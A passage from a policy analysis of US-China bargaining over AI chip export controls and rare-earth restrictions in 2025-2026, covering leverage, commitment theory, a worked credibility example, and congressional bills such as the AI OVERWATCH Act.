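Limits on chips work much more slowly. Suppose two AI developers start with equal computing power and only one can buy more chips. If its computing power grows 4.2-fold a year, McGuire's growth rate for leading training runs, the other will have 24 per cent as much after one year and less than 6 per cent after two. But after one week, when a carmaker with a week's stock has to stop production, the other developer is less than 3 per cent behind. In practice it would fall behind even more slowly, because it could buy Chinese chips or rent foreign ones.

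This difference matters in negotiations with deadlines of a few months. Bert Hofman, a former World Bank director for China, thought Beijing had learned from the London deal that its control of minerals gave it real leverage. He also thought the United States seemed more eager for a deal, according to an article republished by WTO Center. After Busan, The Wire China (2025) wrote that China's rare-earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls.

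The case for American strength rests on the US lead in chips. At the CFR briefing, McGuire said China's AI chips were about one-eighth as good as American ones and that China made about one-tenth as many. Together, those figures imply that the United States adds about 80 times as much new computing power as China. He estimated that the 750,000 H200s licensed by then would triple the computing power China could add in 2026. Before the Beijing summit, a former US diplomat cited by Semafor argued that superiority in chips and AI still gave Washington an advantage.

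But Washington can only bargain with chips if Beijing is willing to take them. According to McGuire, Trump said that when chip exports came up in Beijing, Xi replied that he wanted to make his own. China's import limits support this, although Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* points out that Chinese companies still depend on some advanced American chips. The US lead in chips is therefore more useful for withholding them than for bargaining, because withholding them slows Chinese AI development whether or not Beijing asks for them.

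Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University, doubts that China's position in rare earths is as strong as it looks. In *Why China also Depends on Western Economies for Rare Earths* (2025), he argues that processing capacity gives a country real leverage only if it also has the raw material. The IEA's figures for 2024 suggest that about a third of the magnet rare earths China refined came from foreign mines. Those mines could in principle stop supplying China, but there is little capacity elsewhere to refine their ore.

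Some analysts think Beijing also gained most from the three summits held in 2026. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University told Reuters that China had achieved its goal of "dragging things out". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the United States had gained nothing strategically, while China had won more room on Taiwan and an easing of the "technology embargo". The published results partly support this view, because China's new commitments were few and vague.

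Wang's conclusion gives too little weight to the truce itself, which has kept China's broadest controls from taking effect. At the May briefing, Rush Doshi of CFR warned that Beijing wanted to lock in favourable terms for several years and present later American moves as violations. If that was Beijing's aim, it has not stopped Washington from acting. The US rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

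### Did the truce buy time?

In *The Rare Earth Pause*, Herndon (2025) makes the fullest case that Washington gained by waiting. He argued in December 2025 that China's leverage was at its peak, because plants in the United States, Australia, Canada and Brazil would start or expand production over the next two years. He expected American magnet output to reach about 19,500 tonnes by 2028, roughly the country's current consumption. He predicted that by November 2026 China could still cut off supplies, but with much less effect, and that Chinese producers would then permanently lose customers to foreign rivals.

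One of the new plants has started selling magnets roughly on schedule. USA Rare Earth reported its first magnet sale from Stillwater, Oklahoma, in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *USA Rare Earth Targets Stillwater Line 1b Addition for Q2 2027* (2026). The company plans to add a production line in spring 2027, raising the plant's target capacity to 1,200 tonnes a year. That is about 6 per cent of the output Herndon expects by 2028, and would replace just over two months of direct Chinese shipments at the August 2026 rate.

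The April rules already restricted dysprosium and terbium and stayed in force, so the truce did not secure either element while the new plants were under construction. Herndon, who considered these two elements the most important for weapons, also wrote as though the October controls were what restricted them.

CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* estimates that new capacity would take "years, not months" to build. China built its own position through decades of state planning. The last step, in 2021, merged six major producers into two, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025).

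In May 2026 S&P Global reported that an easing of tensions could also push down prices and undermine billions of dollars of investment in higher-cost production outside China. Herndon answers that governments protect their producers with price floors and long-term purchase agreements. Those measures help only the companies that receive them, and *Controlled scarcity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an American effort to build a parallel supply chain inside a single company, MP Materials.

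Baskaran is more hopeful about cooperation between countries. In *China's rare earth clampdown backfired*, she says the restrictions pushed governments to coordinate investment in mines and factories outside China. But according to Newsroom America, she has also said that most of the 40-plus minerals agreements the United States has signed in Trump's second term are not legally binding.

China could also use the time. Asia Society's *Asia ASAP* predicted that Beijing might spend the truce building the bureaucracy it needed to apply its controls more precisely. China has since exported more magnets than ever while sending fewer to the United States, which is consistent with that prediction. Chinese chipmakers have also had another year to expand.

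An expert quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi brokered a truce in the trade war* warned after the Busan meeting that negotiating with Beijing for "brief moments of supply chain relief" would become the norm unless Washington coordinated supplies with its allies. A year later, the two governments extended their main suspensions by only two months.

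## Can export controls stay credible once they are negotiable?

American and Chinese negotiators have met often since May 2025, so every concession affects what the other side expects at the next meeting. Critics of the truces think Washington has shown Beijing that even American security controls are negotiable. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". The truces' defenders think a government can trade some controls and still hold firm on others.

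### Denial and leverage need different promises

A government that uses an export control to deny its rival a product wants the rival to believe that no offer will lift the control. If it uses the control as leverage, it wants the rival to believe that a good enough offer will lift it and nothing else will. A government can take these two positions on different controls, but it can hardly take both on the same one.

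Export controls meant to deny China chips can work even if Beijing doubts that Washington will keep them, because a chip that never reaches China cannot train a Chinese model. But if Beijing thinks the controls are negotiable, it has a reason to look for something to trade for their removal, or for a way to make them painful for the United States. Controls meant as leverage depend on Beijing's beliefs from the start, because Beijing will offer nothing if it expects no relief.

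The political scientist Daniel Drezner made a similar distinction in an interview with the Center on National Security, saying that people normally think of sanctions as a quid pro quo, but the United States sometimes also uses them for long-term containment, to weaken the other country. Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, describes how pursuing both aims can undermine bargaining. American officials publicly demanded specific concessions from Iraq in the 1990s and from Iran after 2018, while many of them hoped the sanctions would bring down both governments. Leaders who think a rival wants to remove them have little reason to bargain. Drezner argues that the Obama administration got its nuclear deal with Iran because it signaled that it no longer sought regime change.

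Gina Raimondo said in 2023 that the United States would not let China catch up. A Chinese leader who believed her would not trade rare-earth magnets for chips, because he would expect Washington to restrict the next important chip anyway.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explains how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a binding bet of $5,000 with someone else that he will not pay more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot get out of it.

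Refusing to discuss a subject can protect a government in much the same way. Schelling writes that in talks about tariffs on cheese and cars, one side might threaten a punitive tariff on some other product. The threat is useless for the moment if the other side's negotiators have no authority to discuss that product. Raimondo similarly kept chip controls off the agenda by refusing to negotiate over national security. Beijing had long asked Washington to link export controls to trade talks, according to Transport Topics, and in London it succeeded.

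Schelling also warned that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the adversary doubt the next one. He advised negotiators who have to concede to find an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the old commitment that convinces the adversary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered such an excuse in July 2025 when he called the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, but he undermined it by also saying that the United States had offered the chip in exchange for magnets.

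A concession can increase leverage. The think tank CNAS (2019) argued that American offers to lift sanctions work only if the United States has a record of honouring them, and that its failures to follow through with Iran and Cuba had damaged that record. By this standard, BIS made American promises more credible in July 2025 when it lifted the restrictions on chip-design software after the London deal, but it also made American refusals to lift controls less credible.

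According to Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, governments threaten adversaries more readily than allies but get less from them, because an adversary expects more disputes and fears that giving in will weaken it in the next one. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq refused to leave even though sanctions cost it about half its national product. Israel, an ally, agreed to freeze new settlements in 1992, after a change of government, to get American guarantees for $10 billion in loans.

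Drezner expects the target of an adversary's pressure to make moderate concessions if a deadlock would hurt it much more than the country applying the pressure, and minor ones otherwise. The truces fit this fairly well, since both governments mostly suspended measures rather than repealing them. If he is right, Washington's concessions in 2025 may be better evidence of how much the magnet shortage hurt than of a general willingness to bargain over controls.

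Few countries had been able to put the United States under such pressure before. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how a state that controls a central point in a global network can gather information from it or deny adversaries access, as the United States did to fight terrorism and nuclear proliferation. Their later essay in Foreign Affairs, *The Weaponized World Economy*, treats the London deal as the start of an age in which other countries do the same to the United States.

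Fishman, also writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that a country needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership, to have this kind of power. Nvidia has one in AI chips, with more than 85 per cent of the market by his figures, and China has one in refining rare earths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

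### An illustrative example

The critics' main argument is that one concession makes China more likely to impose another counter-control. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose Beijing gains 10 units if a new restriction on a mineral wins a concession on an American security control. Beijing loses 3 units in sales and goodwill whether or not the restriction works. If the chance of a concession is *p*, Beijing's expected gain is 10*p* − 3, so the restriction is worth imposing only if *p* is above 30 per cent.

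Beijing doesn't know how firm Washington is. It puts the chance at 20 per cent that Washington is a "trader", which would concede 80 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent that it is "firm", and would concede only 10 per cent of the time.

In 100 such situations, Washington would be a trader in 20 and concede in 16 of those. It would be firm in the other 80 and concede in 8 of those. The chance of a concession is therefore 24 per cent, which is too low for Beijing to act for the sake of a concession alone.

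But Beijing might impose a restriction for another reason, as it did in April 2025 in retaliation for tariffs. If Washington then concedes, Beijing puts the chance that it faces a trader at two thirds, because Washington is a trader in 16 of the 24 situations in which it concedes. The chance of another concession is two thirds of 80 per cent plus one third of 10 per cent, or about 57 per cent, which makes a second restriction well worth imposing.

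Suppose Beijing imposes it and Washington refuses. In 300 situations after a first concession, Washington would be a trader in 200 and refuse in 40 of those. It would be firm in the other 100 and refuse in 90 of those. Traders therefore account for 40 of the 130 refusals, or about 31 per cent. Since a trader concedes 80 per cent of the time and a firm Washington 10 per cent, the chance of a concession next time is about 32 per cent.

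| What Beijing has seen | Chance that Washington is a trader | Chance of a concession next time | Expected gain from a new restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 per cent | 24 per cent | −0.60 |
| One concession | 67 per cent | 57 per cent | +2.67 |
| One concession, then one refusal | 31 per cent | 32 per cent | +0.15 |

The refusal does not quite undo the concession because, with these numbers, a trader is eight times as likely as a firm government to concede, while a firm government is only four and a half times as likely as a trader to refuse. Washington would have to refuse again to bring the chance well below 30 per cent, to about 16.

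The result also depends on what Washington gives up. Suppose it drops a restriction it created only for the talks, which a trader would do 90 per cent of the time and a firm government 80 per cent. Beijing learns very little from this, and its estimate of the chance that Washington would drop a real security control rises only from 24 to 25 per cent. The software and ethane restrictions of May 2025 were probably closer to this case, and the H20 control to the original one.

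The model leaves out some things that would discourage Beijing. It keeps the cost of a restriction at 3, but this should rise as foreign buyers find substitutes. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* points out that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars without rare earths in their motors. Washington can also retaliate, as Trump threatened to do with an additional 100 per cent tariff in October 2025. American negotiators also know that Beijing is watching, so they may refuse a small concession to protect their reputation for the next round.

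The model also treats Washington as a single actor with a fixed character, but officials disagree with each other and presidents leave office. It assumes that Beijing restricts minerals only to win concessions, although China also wants to keep them from the American armed forces. It leaves out Beijing's reputation, which matters just as much when American officials decide whether to believe a Chinese refusal.

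### Testing the critics' claims

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* makes the fullest case against bargaining over export controls. It mainly argues that rivals and allies have good reason to question the whole system once Washington trades away measures it had called nonnegotiable. Critics draw four more specific conclusions from this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

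#### More Chinese counter-controls

The events of 2025 fit the critics' prediction fairly well, since China won relief from American restrictions with its April controls and then imposed much broader ones in October. But the April controls came before any American concession. The October controls were partly a response to the Affiliates Rule, so China might have imposed them even if Washington had conceded nothing in the summer.

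Later events fit less well. China is not known to have imposed a new control in 2026 to get better American chips. It blacklisted ten American companies that June, but in retaliation for the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies.

CSIS argues that undisciplined American behaviour has in effect given China licence to do the same, and cites the controls China imposed on Japan in January 2026. In the first two months, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and rare-earth shipments by 78 per cent. Japan still received more magnets than usual that winter, so China seems to have restricted raw materials much more than finished magnets. But the case is poor evidence that American bargaining changed China's behaviour, because China had already restricted rare-earth exports in 2010.

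Burnham (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, doubts that China needs to impose new controls. He thinks Washington's new chip sales show that Beijing can now apply pressure quietly, because American officials are so worried about trade ties. This is hard to test, since quiet pressure and Nvidia's lobbying would each explain why Trump approved the H200 without any known Chinese concession.

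There is better evidence that bargaining made Washington hesitate to impose new controls. CSIS believes that the June 2025 deal included at least an implicit American promise to hold them back, and that Washington paused almost all actions affecting China after the Busan summit. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems Hesitant to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025), the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said he was unsure when the administration would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, because a trade deal might cover export controls. The pause lasted about a year, until BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026.

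#### Less support from allies

Allies have reason to be wary, because a Dutch or Japanese company that stops selling equipment to China at Washington's request may lose the business for nothing if Washington later makes a deal. A panelist at an August 2025 event warned that European and other allies might back away from plans to depend less on China if they kept seeing Washington bargain with its controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025).

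This was a forecast, and it assumes that allies followed Washington because they trusted its reasons. They also did so under pressure. CSIS notes that BIS claimed authority over machines made by the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands adopted comparable controls. Washington can still apply such pressure, but it needs more of it if its partners think the policy may soon change.

#### More lobbying by companies

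The clearest evidence for this claim is that Nvidia won permission to sell the H20 to China after Jensen Huang met Trump. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says Nvidia has gone from the main target of American technology controls to the main influence on them, at least for now. Other companies can see that meeting the president may get them further than redesigning a chip to comply with the controls.

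Companies had strong reasons to lobby even before any control was up for negotiation with China. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) trace this to a change in who pays for research. In 1960 the US government funded 65 per cent of American research and development, and technology companies did not want to anger their biggest backer. By 2024 the government's share was 19 per cent. Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

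Bloomfield and Gordon also describe a reversal outside the truces. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to cut off access to the latest models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and restored it 18 days later. The order covered all non-Americans, including those in the United States, so Anthropic in effect had to shut the models off worldwide. Washington can evidently reverse a control quickly when the control hurts an American company.

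Companies both lobby and comply. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 and then applied for licences to sell it. Slow licensing gives companies another reason to complain. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent reported average review times of more than 180 days, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays.

#### Doubts about the security reason

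The May 2025 restrictions gave outsiders good reason to doubt American security claims. Transport Topics reported that none of them seemed intended to last or to be defended on national security grounds.

Many people doubted the national security case for the chip controls before the bargaining began. According to CSIS, Beijing saw the 2022 controls as economic coercion from the start, and critics in the United States and allied countries thought they stretched the meaning of national security. The 2025 deals gave these sceptics a better argument, but it is hard to say how many new sceptics they created.

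There is little evidence about how courts would treat negotiable export controls. US law blocks most ordinary challenges to BIS decisions, so judges may never have to decide whether trading a control away undermines the security reason for it. The Supreme Court's ruling limiting the president's power to impose certain tariffs may matter more. CEPA's *US Chips and China* suggests that the administration could turn back to export controls as a result. If so, the president would have more reason to threaten security controls in trade talks.

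### The defence

The ZTE deal of 2018 shows that the United States has used export controls as bargaining chips before, so CSIS's claim that it historically never did is too strong. CSIS also notes that the law allows controls for foreign policy aims such as protecting human rights, and presidents have long restricted exports for political reasons. Jimmy Carter limited grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 after it invaded Afghanistan, which Drezner includes among his case studies of coercion. Ronald Reagan lifted the limits the next year, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, but the United States continued to deny the Soviet Union military technology.

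The grain embargo shows that a government can drop one export restriction and still be believed about others, partly because grain was clearly different from military goods such as missile parts. In 2025 BIS cited military risk for its restrictions on ethane, software and AI chips alike. If BIS had openly called the ethane restriction a foreign policy measure, it could have traded that restriction away with much less damage to its other claims.

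Defenders can also point to the automatic return of the Affiliates Rule, which maintains the threat. Schelling similarly recommended that parties who do not trust each other divide a large exchange into small steps, so that neither can lose much by going first and each can stop if the other cheats. The two-month extensions of November 2026 work this way. But the rule's return is less automatic than it looks, because BIS can always issue another extension.

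The best argument for easing chip controls is that chips become outdated. A limit that denied China the best chips in 2023 may cover fairly ordinary ones a few years later. *Back to the Future* calls this approach a sliding scale, in contrast to controls meant to freeze China's technology. White House spokesman Kush Desai used the same idea to defend the H20 sales, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chip was far from the most advanced American technology, that Chinese competitors to it already existed, and that the administration still required a licence.

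A sliding scale can be credible if the government explains in advance how it will move. Schelling thought negotiators could hardly commit themselves to an odd figure such as $2.07 an hour, because the other side would ask why they could not accept a few cents less. A figure based on a principle, such as a rise in line with the cost of living, is easier to defend. John Moolenaar's proposal to tie the limit to Chinese production relied on such a principle. BIS instead fitted its January 2026 ceilings to existing products, so Beijing could reasonably ask why it should not raise them to fit the next product.

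Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. This partly supports the case for using controls in negotiations, since Washington loses less by trading away a control that would not have worked. But China should also be willing to concede less to have it removed.

Finally, Washington has sometimes held firm, as when Trump kept Blackwell chips out of the Busan deal. This roughly matches the refusal that follows a concession on the H20 in the illustrative example, although China may never have asked for Blackwell. Less than six weeks later, Trump approved H200 sales to China. If Beijing counts that as a second concession, the chance of another in the example rises to 65 per cent. If it attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying, it learns much less about how Washington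 responds to Chinese pressure.

The November 2026 rule is stronger evidence for the defence, because BIS tightened a major control during the truce and just before a summit. The policy of denial still has powerful supporters. In April 2026 Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, who each chaired a House committee, said after a classified briefing that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American lead. In a statement from the House Intelligence Committee, they called for an end to Beijing's access to American technology, including remote access.

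### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials reject the American security argument. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new rule coercion on 17 November 2026 and accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. On this view, the United States had little credibility on security to lose by bargaining over the controls.

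MOFCOM also said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). No published text of the truce contains an American promise not to impose new chip controls. But if CSIS is right that Washington made that promise implicitly, Chinese officials may sincerely regard the rule as a breach.

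China's own controls raise the same doubts. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that they safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability. Yet MOFCOM suspended its near-ban on gallium alongside the truce. If a trade deal is enough to suspend it, American officials can reasonably doubt that security was its main purpose. China never suspended its ban on dual-use exports to American military users, which makes that ban more credible as a security measure.

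Beijing still seems to think that the November rule is negotiable. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blame the rule on divisions inside the Trump administration, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She called Trump "Xi's best option" and thought Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" with friendly American officials before the G20 summit in December. If Chinese officials share her view, the new rule has not convinced them that Washington will refuse to bargain, and they may think they just need to reach the right person.

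### What would tell the two accounts apart

Critics see the H20 and H200 decisions as the start of a pattern, while defenders see them as adjustments for ageing chips. Both accounts can explain most of what has happened so far. Another quiet extension of the truce in January 2027 would not show which is right, because neither government would have tested the other.

A better test would be a Chinese demand for relief from the November rule, backed by a real shortage of magnets or yttrium in American factories. If BIS weakened the rule in return for minerals, without new evidence about how Chinese companies use foreign data centres, the critics' account would look much stronger. If BIS kept the rule despite the shortage, the defenders could show that Washington still separates the controls it trades from the ones it needs.

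BIS might also relax the rule and say the chips had aged. That explanation would be believable if BIS had published its standard before the talks and applied it to countries that had offered nothing in return. It would be much less believable if the change covered only China and took effect on the day China resumed its shipments.

The text of the rule may not show whether a control has been loosened, because BIS could approve more licences without changing it. Outsiders would then need the licensing records, and Congress released the H200 records only six months after the period they covered.

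## Attempts by Congress and allies to limit bargaining over controls

The president can bargain over export controls because Congress, which has the constitutional power to regulate foreign trade, has delegated much of that power to the executive branch through the Export Control Reform Act. This allowed BIS to ease its policy on the H200 in January 2026 without a vote in Congress. Several bills would return some of this power to Congress. By 5 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include three of them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, but Congress had not yet passed the final version.

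### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the original text, let Congress review licences but banned no chip outright. Mast later offered a stricter version as an amendment to the House's defence bill, published in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would treat chips for China as follows:

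| Chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H20 | Licence and congressional review, because of its memory bandwidth |
| H200 and AMD's MI325X | Licence and congressional review |
| Any chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell chips | Refusal |
| Any data-centre chip first sold after 1 January 2026 with a score of 4,800 or more | Refusal |

BIS already uses 21,000 as the ceiling for case-by-case review but can raise it at any time. The bill would set that ceiling in law.

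Before approving an H200 licence, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. It would then have to wait at least 30 days, or 60 if it sent them between 10 July and 7 September. If Trump offered China more H200s on 10 January 2027, when the truce expires, BIS could not license them before 9 February.

BIS would also have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports the Chinese military, even indirectly. This requirement could restrict sales more than the waiting period would. BIS would struggle to certify this for the four approved buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

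Congress would find it hard to use its power to block a licence. It would have to enact a joint resolution within the review period, which requires either the president's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto. Mast copied this procedure from the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which blocked a sale. The original bill included fast-track rules for the vote, but the June text leaves them out.

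Congress has more influence over arms sales before the formal review begins. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, explains that the department consults the committees privately, typically for 20 to 40 days, and generally holds a sale back if a senior member objects. This is only a custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration overrode such an objection and went ahead with $8 billion of sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips while the administration opposes the policy behind the bill.

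The bill would also cancel all existing licences to export these chips to China. BIS would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, but the administration could not let H200 sales resume without it.

The June text's ban on Blackwell has no end date, although news reports simplify it to a two-year ban. BIS could not change the technical limits until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. It could then raise them if an interagency committee agreed and the change would not harm national security.

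Senate negotiators later cut the two years to 18 months. If the shorter period worked in the same way and the administration submitted its strategy at the end of January 2027, BIS could raise the limits from the end of July 2028, almost six months before the end of Trump's term. Under the original period, BIS could not have raised them until after he left office.

### From the committee vote to the defence bill

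The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. Axios reported that the Blackwell ban was part of a bipartisan agreement. The committee's top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, would have preferred to ban the H200 too, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Republicans voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security. The committee therefore broadly supported reviewing H200 sales, but not ending them.

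Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* keeps the 30-day wait but omits a joint resolution. The omission makes little legal difference, because Congress can already pass a law against a particular sale.

By mid-July, senators had added the bill, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to a package of changes to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Bullis, 2026, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*). The Senate's bill stalled until after the November elections because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war in Iran.

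Pressure for tighter controls grew in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

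On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The agreed AI OVERWATCH text also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Depending on the final wording, it might prevent BIS from bargaining away its November rule on remote use.

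Trump would still have to sign the bill, but he could reject the chip provisions only by vetoing the whole defence bill, which is harder than vetoing a separate chip bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and it overrode his veto of one in January 2021.

### Tracking chips and serving American buyers first

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Its Senate sponsor, Republican Tom Cotton, wants advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report any that buyers divert or tamper with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A version offered for the House defence bill in June would start with a government study of the available methods (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).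 The version in the December package would apparently accept inventory monitoring as an alternative to tracking.

Tracking would make the limits on sales easier to enforce, because BIS would depend less on what Chinese buyers report, but it would not stop a president from trading chips for minerals. It could also add to Chinese suspicions about hidden functions in American chips.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence law after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the Act. Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against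 the bill.

BIS's January rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act keep part of the idea. Mast's original text of the Act required enough supply to meet all American demand, while the June text requires only that a licence not harm chip availability in the United States.

| Bill | Effect on bargaining | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Removes Blackwell for a time; delays and publicises H200 licences | In the agreed defence package, not yet law |
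| Chip Security Act | Little direct effect; improves enforcement | In the agreed defence package, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Makes controls on chipmaking tools harder to trade away | In the agreed defence package, not yet law |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have put American buyers ahead of any promise to China | Dropped in 2025, not law |

### Would Congress tie the president's hands?

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. He shared a social media post saying that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and added, "Correct." His objection is valid if chips are useful in negotiations, because a president barred from licensing Blackwell chips cannot offer them in return for magnets.

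Mast replied that his bill built on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. FDD Action, an advocacy group allied with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill. Its *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) adds that Congress has long overseen arms sales in this way. In its April endorsement of the Senate bill, FDD Action (2026) said the bill would "codify" Trump's ban on exporting the best chips. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, who wanted the president to stay free to change the policy. A better answer is Schelling's argument that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. Beijing would have less reason to threaten magnet supplies to get Blackwell chips if Trump had no power to allow their export.

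Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, said Congress is "not a good regulator" and wanted the congressional review moved to the start of the licensing process to avoid delaying production. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argues for keeping the chip bills out of the defence law to protect the industry. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI argued in September that the Chip Security Act would reinforce foreign fears that American technology "cannot be trusted".

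Khawam notes that a fixed limit can outlast the reasons for it, because Congress may never repeal it. The June text would almost immediately make it illegal to sell China a new data-centre chip with a score of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's, while the older and more powerful H200 would remain eligible for a licence. The clause is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, but it does not account for memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could still seek a licence for a new chip with the H20's processing power and much faster memory.

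The sponsors allowed for changes to the limits after the initial period. Khawam would go further and replace the Blackwell ban with a review of each licence, which would let a president quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. But the record of arms sales shows that a review does little to stop a president determined to sell.

Another objection is that the bill unconstitutionally intrudes on the president's authority over foreign affairs. Khawam finds this objection weak, since presidents regulate exports under powers that Congress gave them. In a law for fiscal year 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter system because of worries about technology reaching China.

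### Publishing licence records

Congress can also examine licences without a new law, as Mast showed when he released the H200 records. The Export Control Reform Act lets the responsible committees obtain licence applications and allows publication when secrecy would be against the national interest.

Officials who expect their decisions to become public have to be ready to defend them, including the choice of buyers, but publication cannot stop a sale that BIS has already approved. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give the committees much the same information before BIS issued a licence, when they could still object.

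The release added to existing pressure on the Commerce Department. According to a headline published alongside Faisal's article, the Senate voted in early December to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he missed a 17 December hearing on Nvidia's chips in China. The records may not have caused the vote, which also followed Huang's resignation and complaints about Lutnick's blacklisting decisions.

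### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. If the defence package passes in December, the new majority will inherit the chip rules. Otherwise, Democrats will have to reintroduce the rules a week before the truce expires.

In either case, the new majority makes close oversight more likely. Meeks and Elizabeth Warren are in line to lead the two committees that would review chip licences, and both want stricter limits than the current bills contain. Warren said in September that Congress should set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China. As chairs, they could call hearings and seek more licence records without Trump's consent.

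A law banning H200 sales is less certain. Democrats will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they would need either many Republican votes or to put the ban in a bill that Trump could not easily reject. The White House denies that it has been weak. Its spokesman Kush Desai said in September that the administration had introduced "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

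### The allies' response

The United States depends on allies to keep chipmaking tools from China, because some of the most important tools are made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The MATCH Act would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' equipment if they had not done so. Negotiators have softened the rules on maintenance, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face a complete ban.

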